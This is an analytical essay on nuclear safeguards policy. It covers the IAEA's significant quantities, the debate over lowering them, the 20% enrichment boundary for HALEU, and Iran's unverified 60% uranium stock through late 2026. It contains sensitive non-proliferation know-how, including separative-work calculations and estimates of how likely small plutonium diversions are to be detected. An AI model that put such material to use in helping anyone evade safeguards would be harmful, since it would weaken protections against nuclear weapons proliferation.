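The US security thresholds are weaker evidence against the IAEA's quantities than they seem. They determine where the United States guards most heavily against thieves, who might combine material from several thefts, and an American agency can impose the cost on American sites. The IAEA monitors governments, on a budget that those governments set, so the 2 kg rule does not show that the SQ should be 2 kg. The 4 kg figure is stronger evidence, because it is an official acknowledgement that half of the IAEA's amount is enough for a weapon. The IAEA could still reply that it is not concerned with what American designers can do.

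American regulators also treat mixtures and chemical forms differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds different materials together:

kilograms of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (kilograms of uranium-233 + kilograms of plutonium) ≥ 5

A company holding 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU therefore reaches the strictest category. By the IAEA's table, the same company has an eighth of an SQ of plutonium and a tenth of an SQ of HEU. The Energy Department raises its threshold for oxides because they need more work than metal, whereas the IAEA keeps the amount at 8 kg for plutonium and allows a little more time for conversion.

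Moore cites a 2016 article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the SQs with the categories of several national regulators. They concluded that the current values could leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. The IAEA's own rules contain possible examples of both. Depleted uranium has a stricter threshold than natural uranium, which is more useful, and separated neptunium has no SQ. The IAEA's governing board decided in 1999 that neptunium's proliferation risk was considerably lower than that of uranium or plutonium. If Goddard and colleagues are right, dividing every SQ by eight would make the system stricter without correcting these mismatches.

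Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, replied in a 2017 letter in the Nonproliferation Review with a formula for the separative work needed to turn uranium of between 2% and 20% enrichment into one SQ of weapon-grade uranium. By this formula, with tails of 0.2%, starting from just under 20% takes less than a third of the work of starting from 4%. Yet the SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235 in both cases, which became a more pressing problem once reactor designers started asking for HALEU. This is an example of the uneven treatment that Goddard and colleagues complained about, and changing the 25 kg figure would not fix it.

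### The case for keeping 8 kg and 25 kg

The IAEA did not claim that 8 kg was the least anyone could use in a weapon. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and those states preferred the existing figures partly because lower ones would make inspections cost more. The IAEA had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. It spent $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought that could easily double if the agency had to account for smaller losses.

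Bruno Pellaud, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, gave a fuller answer in a letter to the NRDC that September. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the quantities repeatedly. Each time it had weighed the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had not found enough reason for a change. He added that the chance of detection is "a continuum", because there is some probability of catching a diversion of any size.

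Two cases described earlier provide a check on Pellaud's last point. A store holds 200 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, and inspectors open 63 of them at random. A reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and calculates its material balance every month, with a standard error of 6.7 kg and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the approximate probability that inspectors would detect a single removal if they used only these methods.

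| Plutonium taken | Chance of detection in the store | Chance of an alarm at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 95% | 33% |
| 4 kg | 78% | 15% |
| 2 kg | 53% | 9% |
| 1 kg | 32% | 7% |

Pellaud is right about the store, where a government that took 4 kg because it was below the official limit would still face an almost four in five chance of getting caught. That ought to deter most governments. The argument is much weaker at the plant, where taking 1 kg would barely raise the chance of an alarm above the 5% that honest operators already face, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on cameras, seals and their own presence.

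Lowering the SQ would create more work for inspectors, even in the store. To keep a 95% chance of detection with an SQ of 1 kg, they would have to open about 190 of the 200 cans. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it can't hold everywhere, because detection deadlines depend on the form of the material, not the amount. A monthly check at a large plant could stay monthly. Much of the extra work would come from bigger samples, and from laboratories and small stores that would count as holding a full SQ for the first time. Cochran and Paine accepted that inspectors would have to visit small stocks more often.

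The model safeguards agreement would also need review. It lets a state request an exemption from safeguards for up to 1 kg of plutonium, which would be a whole SQ under the NRDC's figures.

The IAEA's defenders also point to the purpose of the SQs. Thomas Shea, an IAEA official, wrote in 1992 that they relate to a first nuclear explosive made by a country without nuclear weapons. Such a country has never tested a nuclear explosive, will probably waste some material, and may well want extra in case the design underperforms. On this view, 8 kg is a reasonable estimate of how much it would try to collect, even if a more experienced country could manage with less. The argument is decent for countries with modest nuclear industries but much less convincing for Japan or Germany, and the IAEA uses the same figure for every country.

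Weapons specialists disagreed about the proposal. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure reduced "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less". William Quirk, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, thought a cut to four kilograms, or to one or two, probably made sense if it was economically feasible. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer, thanked the NRDC for a public service. But Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, thought announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake", because it wasn't clear that terrorists could build a weapon with so little. His objection addresses only part of the proposal, because the IAEA is mainly trying to catch governments.

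In 2021 Cochran still held his view, and told Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* that the values had been obsolete "for 70 years or so". The IAEA's head of media, Fredrik Dahl, agreed that they hadn't changed, but turned to the agency's safeguards measures instead. Moore takes a middle position. If a state can divert enough material for a weapon without the IAEA noticing, there is arguably a "hole" in the system, and governments should admit it, keep reassessing it and lower the figures if the risk becomes too great. Moore's position seems right. The affordability argument is a good reason to accept the 8 kg figure, but it is not evidence that a capable state would need 8 kg, and officials have sometimes treated it as if it were.

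### Counting bombs in significant quantities

Journalists and governments use the SQ to convert a stockpile into a number of bombs, which it was never meant to do. Cochran and Paine thought this understated the danger. The CIA had estimated that North Korea had separated 8 or 9 kg of plutonium, which by this conversion was enough for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine argued that with better techniques it could be enough for five or more.

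For uranium, careless use of the same unit has produced the opposite error. In *Significant Quantities Rant*, Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012) complained about an Israeli official's claim that Iran's 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% would be enough for up to four weapons if enriched further. That stock contained 20 kg of uranium-235, which is less than one SQ even before enrichment losses. They found a similar slip in a White House statement that the United States had removed more than 400 kg of HEU from other countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". The figure of 16 is 400 divided by 25, but the SQ counts only the uranium-235, and much of the HEU came from Soviet-built research reactors whose fuel was far below weapon grade. If the average enrichment was 36%, the 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or a little under six SQs.

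They also counted two bombs by converting the 400 kg into 52 effective kilograms and dividing by 25. This method allows for the greater difficulty of using uranium at low enrichment, but it mixes a 1960s scheduling unit with a threshold that the IAEA defines by uranium-235 content. The count for the same shipment can therefore be two, six or sixteen bombs, depending on the units used.

Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues found the NRDC's case convincing, at least for states that know how to make efficient weapons. They still wanted to keep the SQ as a reference point, because the amount in a Chinese weapon is very different from what a terrorist group would need, and because a government official can quote an agreed international figure without first getting a classified estimate of a particular country's abilities.

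### One figure for every grade of plutonium

The IAEA applies 8 kg to almost all plutonium, whether it came from a military reactor or from the used fuel of a power station. Some engineers think this is too strict, which is the opposite of the NRDC's criticism.

The United States has held for decades that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in nuclear weapons. The Energy Department concluded in a 1997 assessment of plutonium storage and disposal that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" can go into a weapon, with nearly pure plutonium-238 as the only realistic exception. Reactor-grade plutonium is less convenient to work with, but both unsophisticated and advanced states could use it. A Canadian anti-nuclear group, CCNR, has republished part of the assessment as *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*. Garwin and Mark, who had disagreed about lowering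 the SQ, both wrote during the 1990s that reactor-grade plutonium is usable.

Some facts support the dissenters, and the department itself supplied several of them. Every country that had made plutonium weapons by then had chosen to produce weapon-grade material for them. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium, which would have made little sense if the difference between the two grades hardly mattered.

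Pellaud, who had signed the IAEA's reply to the NRDC, became one of the dissenters after he left the agency. He argued in 2002 that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is not easily used in weapons, and that plutonium that has been through a reactor twice is practically useless for them. He wanted controls to recognise several categories of plutonium instead of one. The German nuclear engineer Günter Kessler and his colleagues later argued that a plutonium-238 share far below 80% would make plutonium unusable in a weapon.

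The SQ applies to any material for which nobody can exclude the possibility of an explosive, not just the material a government is most likely to choose. If the IAEA wanted to predict that choice, the record of past programmes would be good evidence, and a separate category for reactor-grade plutonium would make sense. But a government that would prefer something better might still use reactor-grade plutonium, especially if it has tonnes of it and no other kind. The successful American test of 1962 is also hard to dismiss, although the Energy Department has said little about the material used.

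A lighter category for reactor-grade plutonium would also relax the rules for much of the material that the 8 kg figure exists to control, because most of the separated plutonium that belongs to countries without nuclear weapons came from power reactors. The 8 kg figure is slightly more cautious for reactor-grade plutonium than for weapon-grade, but the difference is much too small to rebut an argument for cutting the figure eightfold.

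### Iraq's undeclared programme

By the time the NRDC wrote to Blix, the IAEA had a more urgent problem. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of it was close to the research sites the IAEA had been inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

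Materials accounting could not have found the hidden plants, because it covers only the uranium a state has declared. The accounts at every declared site can balance to the gram while a plant a few kilometres away enriches uranium from an unrecorded source. Reducing the SQ to 1 kg or the detection deadline to one day would not have helped.

Declared material still mattered, though. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its safeguarded research reactors. The war interrupted the work. Iraq was attempting abrupt diversion, which the IAEA had considered the less likely way for a state to cheat, while also building secret plants. So there was still a case for frequent checks on small stocks of HEU, and the episode gave the NRDC a better argument than most of those it used.

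The IAEA already had a legal basis for a wider search. The agreements that treaty members sign cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they have failed to declare. But the IAEA had concentrated on declared facilities, and it now had to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

Until 1992 a state had to send the IAEA design information for a new plant only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, when the building could be nearly finished. The IAEA's board then required states to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it or authorise construction. An unreported construction site is therefore a violation in itself, and inspectors don't have to show that any uranium has gone in.

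In 1993 the IAEA started a broader reform called Programme 93+2. It could carry out some of the measures under existing agreements, but others needed states to grant it new rights, and these went into the Additional Protocol of 1997. Among other things, a state with the protocol must tell the agency about its uranium mines and ore-processing plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted an international authority to own uranium mining, whereas the protocol requires states to report it. If the agency knows roughly how much uranium a country produces, it is harder for the country to supply a secret plant unnoticed.

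Pellaud had told the NRDC in 1994 that the IAEA was studying the quantities together with these new measures, and that a proposal would go to its board the following March. The new measures went ahead and the quantities stayed the same. This was probably the right priority on a limited budget, because secret enrichment plants were no longer hypothetical, while no one had yet caught a state making a bomb from an amount between the NRDC's figure and the IAEA's. But inspectors were less likely to catch a state doing that, so the absence of cases is only weak evidence that 8 kg was low enough.

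### Assessing the state as a whole

The search for undeclared plants has no equivalent of the SQ. Nobody can calculate the probability of detecting a building whose existence is unknown. Inspectors instead compare many kinds of information, such as a country's declarations, its imports and the particles they find on surfaces, and look for inconsistencies.

If a country has the Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency may conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew it in 1999. The IAEA describes its assurances as credible but not absolute. Finding no sign of a hidden plant is more reassuring when inspectors have searched thoroughly and had wide access.

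A country that receives the broader conclusion may get lighter inspections at some of its declared facilities, because a state that had diverted LEU or used fuel would still need an enrichment or reprocessing plant to turn it into weapons material. The IAEA was therefore reducing material accounting in some of the most advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan's, where Cochran and Paine had wanted it to be strictest.

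Since 2004 the agency has called its way of planning inspections for each country the "state-level concept". Its analysts work out the technically plausible acquisition paths and take six factors into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusions the IAEA has drawn so far
- the country's fuel cycle and related technical abilities
- the quality of its own nuclear accounting
- which inspection methods the IAEA is able to use there
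- how well the country cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience in the country

The analysts are not supposed to judge whether the government intends to build a weapon. The concept also gives inspectors no new legal rights, so it cannot make up for a missing Additional Protocol.

Every acquisition path still ends with one SQ in metal form. Under the older system, the IAEA scored inspections against both the quantity and the timeliness goals in its annual evaluation for 2000. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the safeguards department, recalls that the agency put more emphasis on the quantity goal when it drew its conclusions.

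The IAEA now lets a country's technical ability affect how often and how intensively inspectors work there, but not how much material they assume it would need for a bomb. This is hard to justify on technical grounds, because ability determines whether a country could make one with less than 8 kg. A political reason is that an SQ of 4 kg for Germany and 8 kg for a less industrialised country would amount to an official estimate of each one's ability to make bombs, which the IAEA's members would be unlikely to accept.

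The IAEA's glossary normally defines abrupt diversion as the removal of a full SQ in a single action, but a smaller amount may also count if it is a large part of what the country has declared. If a country declared 5 kg of separated plutonium and 4 kg vanished, inspectors could treat the loss as a diversion even though it is only half an SQ.

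## 2019–2026: the 20 per cent line tested by new reactor fuels and by Iran

In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities, but it did not propose changing the 20% boundary for uranium. That boundary determines whether uranium counts as direct-use material, and therefore whether inspectors look for a loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 within a month or 75 kg within a year. New reactor fuels and Iran's enrichment have since tested it. Reactor companies want fuel enriched to just under 20%, which some specialists think a state could already use in a bomb. Iran enriched uranium to 60%, and inspectors have not seen that material since June 2025.

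### How the boundary came to be 20%

The United States first used the 20% limit to decide what uranium it could export. In 1954, as it planned to send research reactors abroad under Atoms for Peace, its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how useful uranium of different enrichments would be in a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran both the weapons programme and civilian nuclear power, concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was useless for a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% was of "weapon significance" if a country had enough of it. The AEC still allowed exports of up to 20%, partly because reactors running on less enriched fuel would cost more, but only in quantities too small to matter for a weapon. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues trace this history in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (*Science*, 2024).

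The export rule therefore depended on both enrichment and quantity, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had proposed in 1946. American regulators later dropped quantity from their domestic rules. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the AEC wrote security rules that exempted any amount of uranium below 20%. In 1979 its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted 20% as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium in its physical protection rule.

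The details are still classified, so Kemp and colleagues can only suggest why. Research reactors were almost the only users of uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. A single reactor held too little for a practical weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who advised the AEC also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a much more attractive bomb material, which would have made weakly enriched uranium a minor worry. But uranium turned out to be more plentiful than geologists had predicted, and plutonium fuel couldn't compete on cost.

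If these explanations are right, the 20% line made sense in the 1960s because of who had such uranium and how much they had. It never rested on a finding that uranium enriched to 19% is harmless. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos weapons chief who later opposed lowering the significant quantities, confirmed to Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%.

How the 20% figure passed into international practice is less clear. The IAEA was already using it in its 1968 rules on exemptions, and the nuclear suppliers made it an operating limit for enrichment plants in 1978. In its first safeguards glossary, in 1980, the IAEA used it to separate direct-use from indirect-use uranium, according to Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Moore quotes.

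*Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (Lyman, 2025) discusses a newly declassified document and calls the origins of the safeguards system "murky". The document is nearly 50 years old and includes the NRC's comments on a State Department cable about uranium with a high fissile content and IAEA safeguards, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), which published the article. American regulators and diplomats were therefore discussing the subject around the time the IAEA was settling its categories. Lyman thinks the document reinforces concerns about reactors that need uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, and the article calls for an international review of them. An old exchange between officials is good evidence of where a rule came from, but weaker evidence of what a bomb-maker could do with such uranium today.

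### Separative work

Uranium's critical mass falls smoothly as enrichment rises past 20%. The effort needed to enrich the uranium further also changes smoothly, although most of that effort comes surprisingly early.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from a function V, which gives a value to a mixture of two isotopes according to how far it is from an even split:

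V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. An enrichment plant takes in one mixture and sends out two purer ones, the product and the tails, so the work it does is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

separative work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

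In the earlier example, 9.6 kg of natural uranium yields 1 kg of fuel at 5% and 8.6 kg of tails at 0.2%. The separative work is 2.65 + 8.6 × 6.19 − 9.6 × 4.89, or about 9 SWU. The fuel contains 50 grams of uranium-235, so this is about 180 SWU per kilogram of uranium-235. Producing a kilogram of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment takes about 255 SWU. Enriching uranium to the level of ordinary reactor fuel therefore takes about 70% of the work needed to make it weapon-grade.

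| Uranium-235 share | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Share of the work to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 142 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | about 70% |
| 20% | 4 | about 91% |
| 60% | 0.7 | about 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100% |

The middle column shows why. Enriching natural uranium to 5% means removing 123 of the 142 uranium-238 atoms that accompany each atom of uranium-235. Going from 5% to 20% removes another 15, and going from 20% to 90% removes fewer than four. The shares depend slightly on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its tails. With tails of 0.3%, the shares at 5% and 20% fall to about 67% and 89%.

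A boundary at 15% or 25% would fit these figures just as well, but the rule needs some number, and a fixed one is practical. Inspectors can measure enrichment precisely, so they and the operator will rarely disagree about which side of the line a cylinder is on, and a government that has promised to stay below 20% can't argue that slightly exceeding it counts as compliance. The number becomes a problem when people mistake it for a physical threshold, as Kemp and colleagues say generations of nuclear professionals did.

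### Fuel just below the line

Many newer reactor designs need fuel enriched to more than the usual 5%. Very small reactors lose so many neutrons that some can't start without HALEU. Most designers would like 19.75%, because extra uranium-235 eases almost every other constraint but fuel above 20% would fall under the rules for HEU. In The Quad Report's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, Lyman said that TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor will use fuel averaging 18.5% and Oklo's small Aurora reactor will use 19.75%.

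The change in quantity matters as much as the enrichment. Research reactors used small amounts, but the new reactor projects need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes, according to Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025). Governments are paying for much of this. In 2018 the US industry's lobbying group asked Washington to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. Congress and the Energy Department responded with up to $4 billion for two demonstration reactors and about $3.4 billion to develop supplies of HALEU and some less enriched uranium. Britain also announced subsidies for HALEU production in January 2024.

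Kemp, Lyman and their co-authors, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, think this policy rests on a mistake about the 20% line. They used unclassified data to estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. A single reactor might then hold enough for a weapon, and a country could have that fuel for legitimate reasons. They warned that if HALEU became a standard fuel without proper restrictions, such countries would be "only days away from a bomb".

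"Days" is an extreme estimate. It matches the time the IAEA assumes a fully prepared country would need to convert HEU metal for use in a weapon, and reactor fuel may need more processing than metal. But the IAEA plans its inspections of HEU and plutonium on the assumption that the country is fully prepared. If uranium at 19.75% is usable in a weapon, it's hard to see why inspectors should assume less preparation.

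The present rules treat two almost identical materials very differently:

| | Uranium at 19.75% | Uranium at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA category | Indirect-use | Direct-use |
| Uranium-235 in one SQ | 75 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium holding one SQ | 380 kg | 125 kg |
| Usual detection goal for fresh material | One year | One month |

A reactor holding 5 tonnes of fuel at 19.75% enrichment has about 13 SQs. At 20%, the same amount of fuel has 40, and inspectors would want to check it twelve times as often. No one thinks the danger triples with that small an increase in enrichment. The rule is either too strict just above 20% or too lax just below it, and may well be both, since the 25 kg figure began as an estimate for weapon-grade uranium.

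Kemp and colleagues wanted American weapons experts to carry out a new review and independent specialists to check it. On existing evidence, they would limit power-reactor fuel to below 10–12% enrichment, and they expected many reactor designs to remain viable under that limit at modest cost. If companies kept using more highly enriched fuel, Kemp and colleagues would require them to guard large quantities of it as closely as HEU. The strictest security rules for HALEU are currently designed to detect a theft early, while those for large amounts of HEU are designed to prevent one.

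The proposal would bring back the quantity test that regulators dropped after 1954. Many research reactors run on uranium enriched to just under 20%, often because governments persuaded their operators to give up HEU, and a new line at 10% alone would put their fuel back in the dangerous category. Applying the stricter rules only to "security-relevant quantities" would largely avoid this. But lowering the international boundary would have wider effects, because the suppliers' guidelines and the possible second stage of the US-Saudi agreement both use 20% as a ceiling and would then allow a country to make direct-use material.

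### The replies and the missing review

The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear scientists and engineers, set out its concerns about the article in an open letter to the editor of *Science*. In a press release, it called the engineering needed to make an explosive from HALEU "highly complex and even impossible for certain fuel types". It thought a unilateral American redefinition of HALEU ill considered, and it objected that the article called for a review while prejudging its outcome.

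The complaint about the review is fair, because Kemp and colleagues wrote that a key outcome should be a "new, technically justified, and lower enrichment limit", which leaves little room for experts to conclude that 20% is fine. Their claim was also more conditional than some of its publicity. The article discusses what follows "if the weapons usability of HALEU is borne out", whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) states without qualification that HALEU "can be used directly to make nuclear weapons".

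The society's point about fuel types is a weaker objection than it looks, because the IAEA already counts plutonium in used fuel as direct-use material despite the processing it needs. By the same logic, HALEU fuel that is hard to process would justify a longer conversion time, but its uranium could still be direct-use. The objection would be stronger if processing were "impossible" even for a state with a full set of chemical plants, but that description applies only to some fuels.

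Even if no one can build a weapon from HALEU directly, a country with an enrichment plant could also extract the uranium from the fuel and enrich it further. At just under 20%, only about 9% of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade remains, compared with 30% for ordinary fuel at 5%. This seems a good reason to inspect HALEU more often than other LEU, even if HALEU's critics are wrong about 12%.

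The US government's response was more open than the society's. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, answered the article in a letter to *Science*, which the agency published as a statement (NNSA (2025)). She was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). She listed reactor type, enrichment, fuel quantity and fuel form as the important factors, which is closer to the AEC's approach of 1954 than to a single line at 20%.

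The planned report does not appear to have come out by late 2026. An earlier National Academies study, *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023), had a chapter on proliferation and security risks and noted that most advanced designs propose using HALEU. Kemp and colleagues cite a recommendation in it as similar to their call for a review, while the society cites the study because it thinks it contradicts their redefinition of the fuel. Both readings can be right, since a study can support a review without favouring a particular outcome. Lyman sat on the committee that wrote the study, so its support for a review is not fully independent of the *Science* article.

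The NRC said in 2023 that HALEU might need extra security measures. A 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the supply of enriched uranium, demand for it and government plans to produce more. The government is thus still preparing to supply HALEU without a public answer to whether it is usable in a weapon. The 1954 conclusion remains the most persuasive evidence that it is, because the people who reached it had access to weapons data and no new reactor industry to defend or oppose. However, outsiders can't check what they meant by a sufficient quantity.

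### Iran's stock in June 2025

Iran's uranium raised no comparable doubt about the category, because its 60% enrichment is far above any proposed boundary. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid members from enriching past 20% under safeguards for peaceful purposes, so the only direct consequence of doing so is that inspectors check the material more often.

A separate 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule that a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched up to 60%.

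By 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the agency estimated this stock at 440.9 kg. That is the weight of the uranium alone, although Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, which also contains fluorine. Treating all of it as 60% enriched gives:

- uranium-235: 440.9 kg × 0.60 = about 265 kg
- significant quantities: 265 ÷ 25 = about 10.6
- uranium holding one SQ: 25 ÷ 0.60 = about 42 kg

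The IAEA writes "up to 60%", so the true totals may be slightly lower. It had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. Those 8 kg contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of an SQ. So on the day the bombing started, the uncertainty in the agency's figure for the stock was well below the smallest loss it was trying to detect.

The stock also included a large amount of less enriched uranium, which the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists by enrichment level. The last two columns in the table use the top of each range.

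| Enrichment | Uranium as hexafluoride | Uranium-235 | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 as LEU or 1.5 as HEU |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The 5% uranium contained more uranium-235 than the 60% uranium, yet it counted for less than half as many SQs and had a detection goal of a year. This ranking seems reasonable, because the 5% uranium would still need nearly a third of the separative work required to reach weapon grade, and 6 tonnes of it is much harder to move or hide than 441 kg of the 60% uranium. The boundary is again awkward in the third row, where the same 184 kg would count for three times as many SQs if it were just over the line.

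News reports usually describe Iran's 60% stock as enough for ten bombs if enriched further, a count that JNS, a news agency, attributes to the IAEA. The condition makes sense for a typical weapon, which uses uranium at around 90%. But uranium at 60% is already direct-use material, so the stock amounts to 10.6 SQs without further enrichment.

### Seventeen months without inspection

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

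On 30 July the agency reminded Iran by letter that its goal was to detect the loss of one SQ of HEU within one month, and that verification was therefore overdue. The agency didn't have to accuse Iran of anything or guess its intentions, because the same deadline would have applied to HEU in any country under the standard rules.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to several sites that the bombing had missed, including the Tehran research reactor, but never regained access to the enrichment plants or the HEU. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to check the material, and Iran refused the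 same day. Another American and Israeli attack on 28 February ended inspections again.

Since that attack, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently on 12–15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. Inspections there are a normal part of safeguards but provide no information about the 60% stock.

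By 13 November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without verifying the HEU, against a goal of one month. It had also missed its usual one-year goal for the less enriched uranium in June. The 17-month gap was more than twenty times the time a fully prepared state would need, by the IAEA's planning estimates, to turn HEU compounds into weapon components. Inspectors could therefore no longer expect to give timely warning if Iran tried to do so, though none of this is evidence that it has.

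The agency has also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors trust an old figure. Without it, they have to find the material and measure it again rather than check a seal and accept last month's weight. In June 2026 the agency said it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The 440.9 kg figure is still the right starting point for an investigation, but it gives the amount as of June 2025.

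If inspectors return to Iran, they will probably have to work out whether any missing uranium was lost or diverted, which is harder than counting cylinders. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes the 60% uranium as likely to have survived the strikes of June 2025, and in March 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his agency believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels. But a shortfall of 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock, would be a full SQ. If Iran said that much lay under rubble or had leaked from a damaged container, inspectors would need enough physical evidence to tell an accident from a diversion.

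### An enrichment plant with no known location

On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network as the uranium, though a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's whereabouts were unknown.

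The two problems are worse together because uranium at 60% has about 2% of the separative work left to reach weapon grade, so even a modest plant could matter. The early-reporting rule of 1992 was meant to prevent this situation. If Iran had still been following it, the IAEA would presumably have known the plant's location and design well before the bombing. The IAEA has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it doesn't know how many Iran has.

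### Why a clear number did not get inspectors in

The quantities and deadlines let the IAEA's members describe the problem in the same terms, citing the same stock by weight and enrichment and the same date after which its verification was late. The agency's board also didn't need proof of diversion to act. On 12 June 2025 it had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over older questions about undeclared material, and had also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

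On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such report in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Council will probably take no action because Russia and China can veto it. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. In the objections quoted, they don't dispute how much uranium Iran had.

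After the board's report in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran didn't comply. Twenty years later the significant quantities were the same, but the permanent members no longer agreed on what to do about Iran. A more accurate measurement or a shorter deadline would not have changed that.

Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States is threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. According to the Associated Press, Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that what it tells the IAEA must stay confidential. In September Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

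The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, rejects any such condition. The four governments say that the IAEA sees no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged sites, and that Iran's legal obligations are not negotiable.

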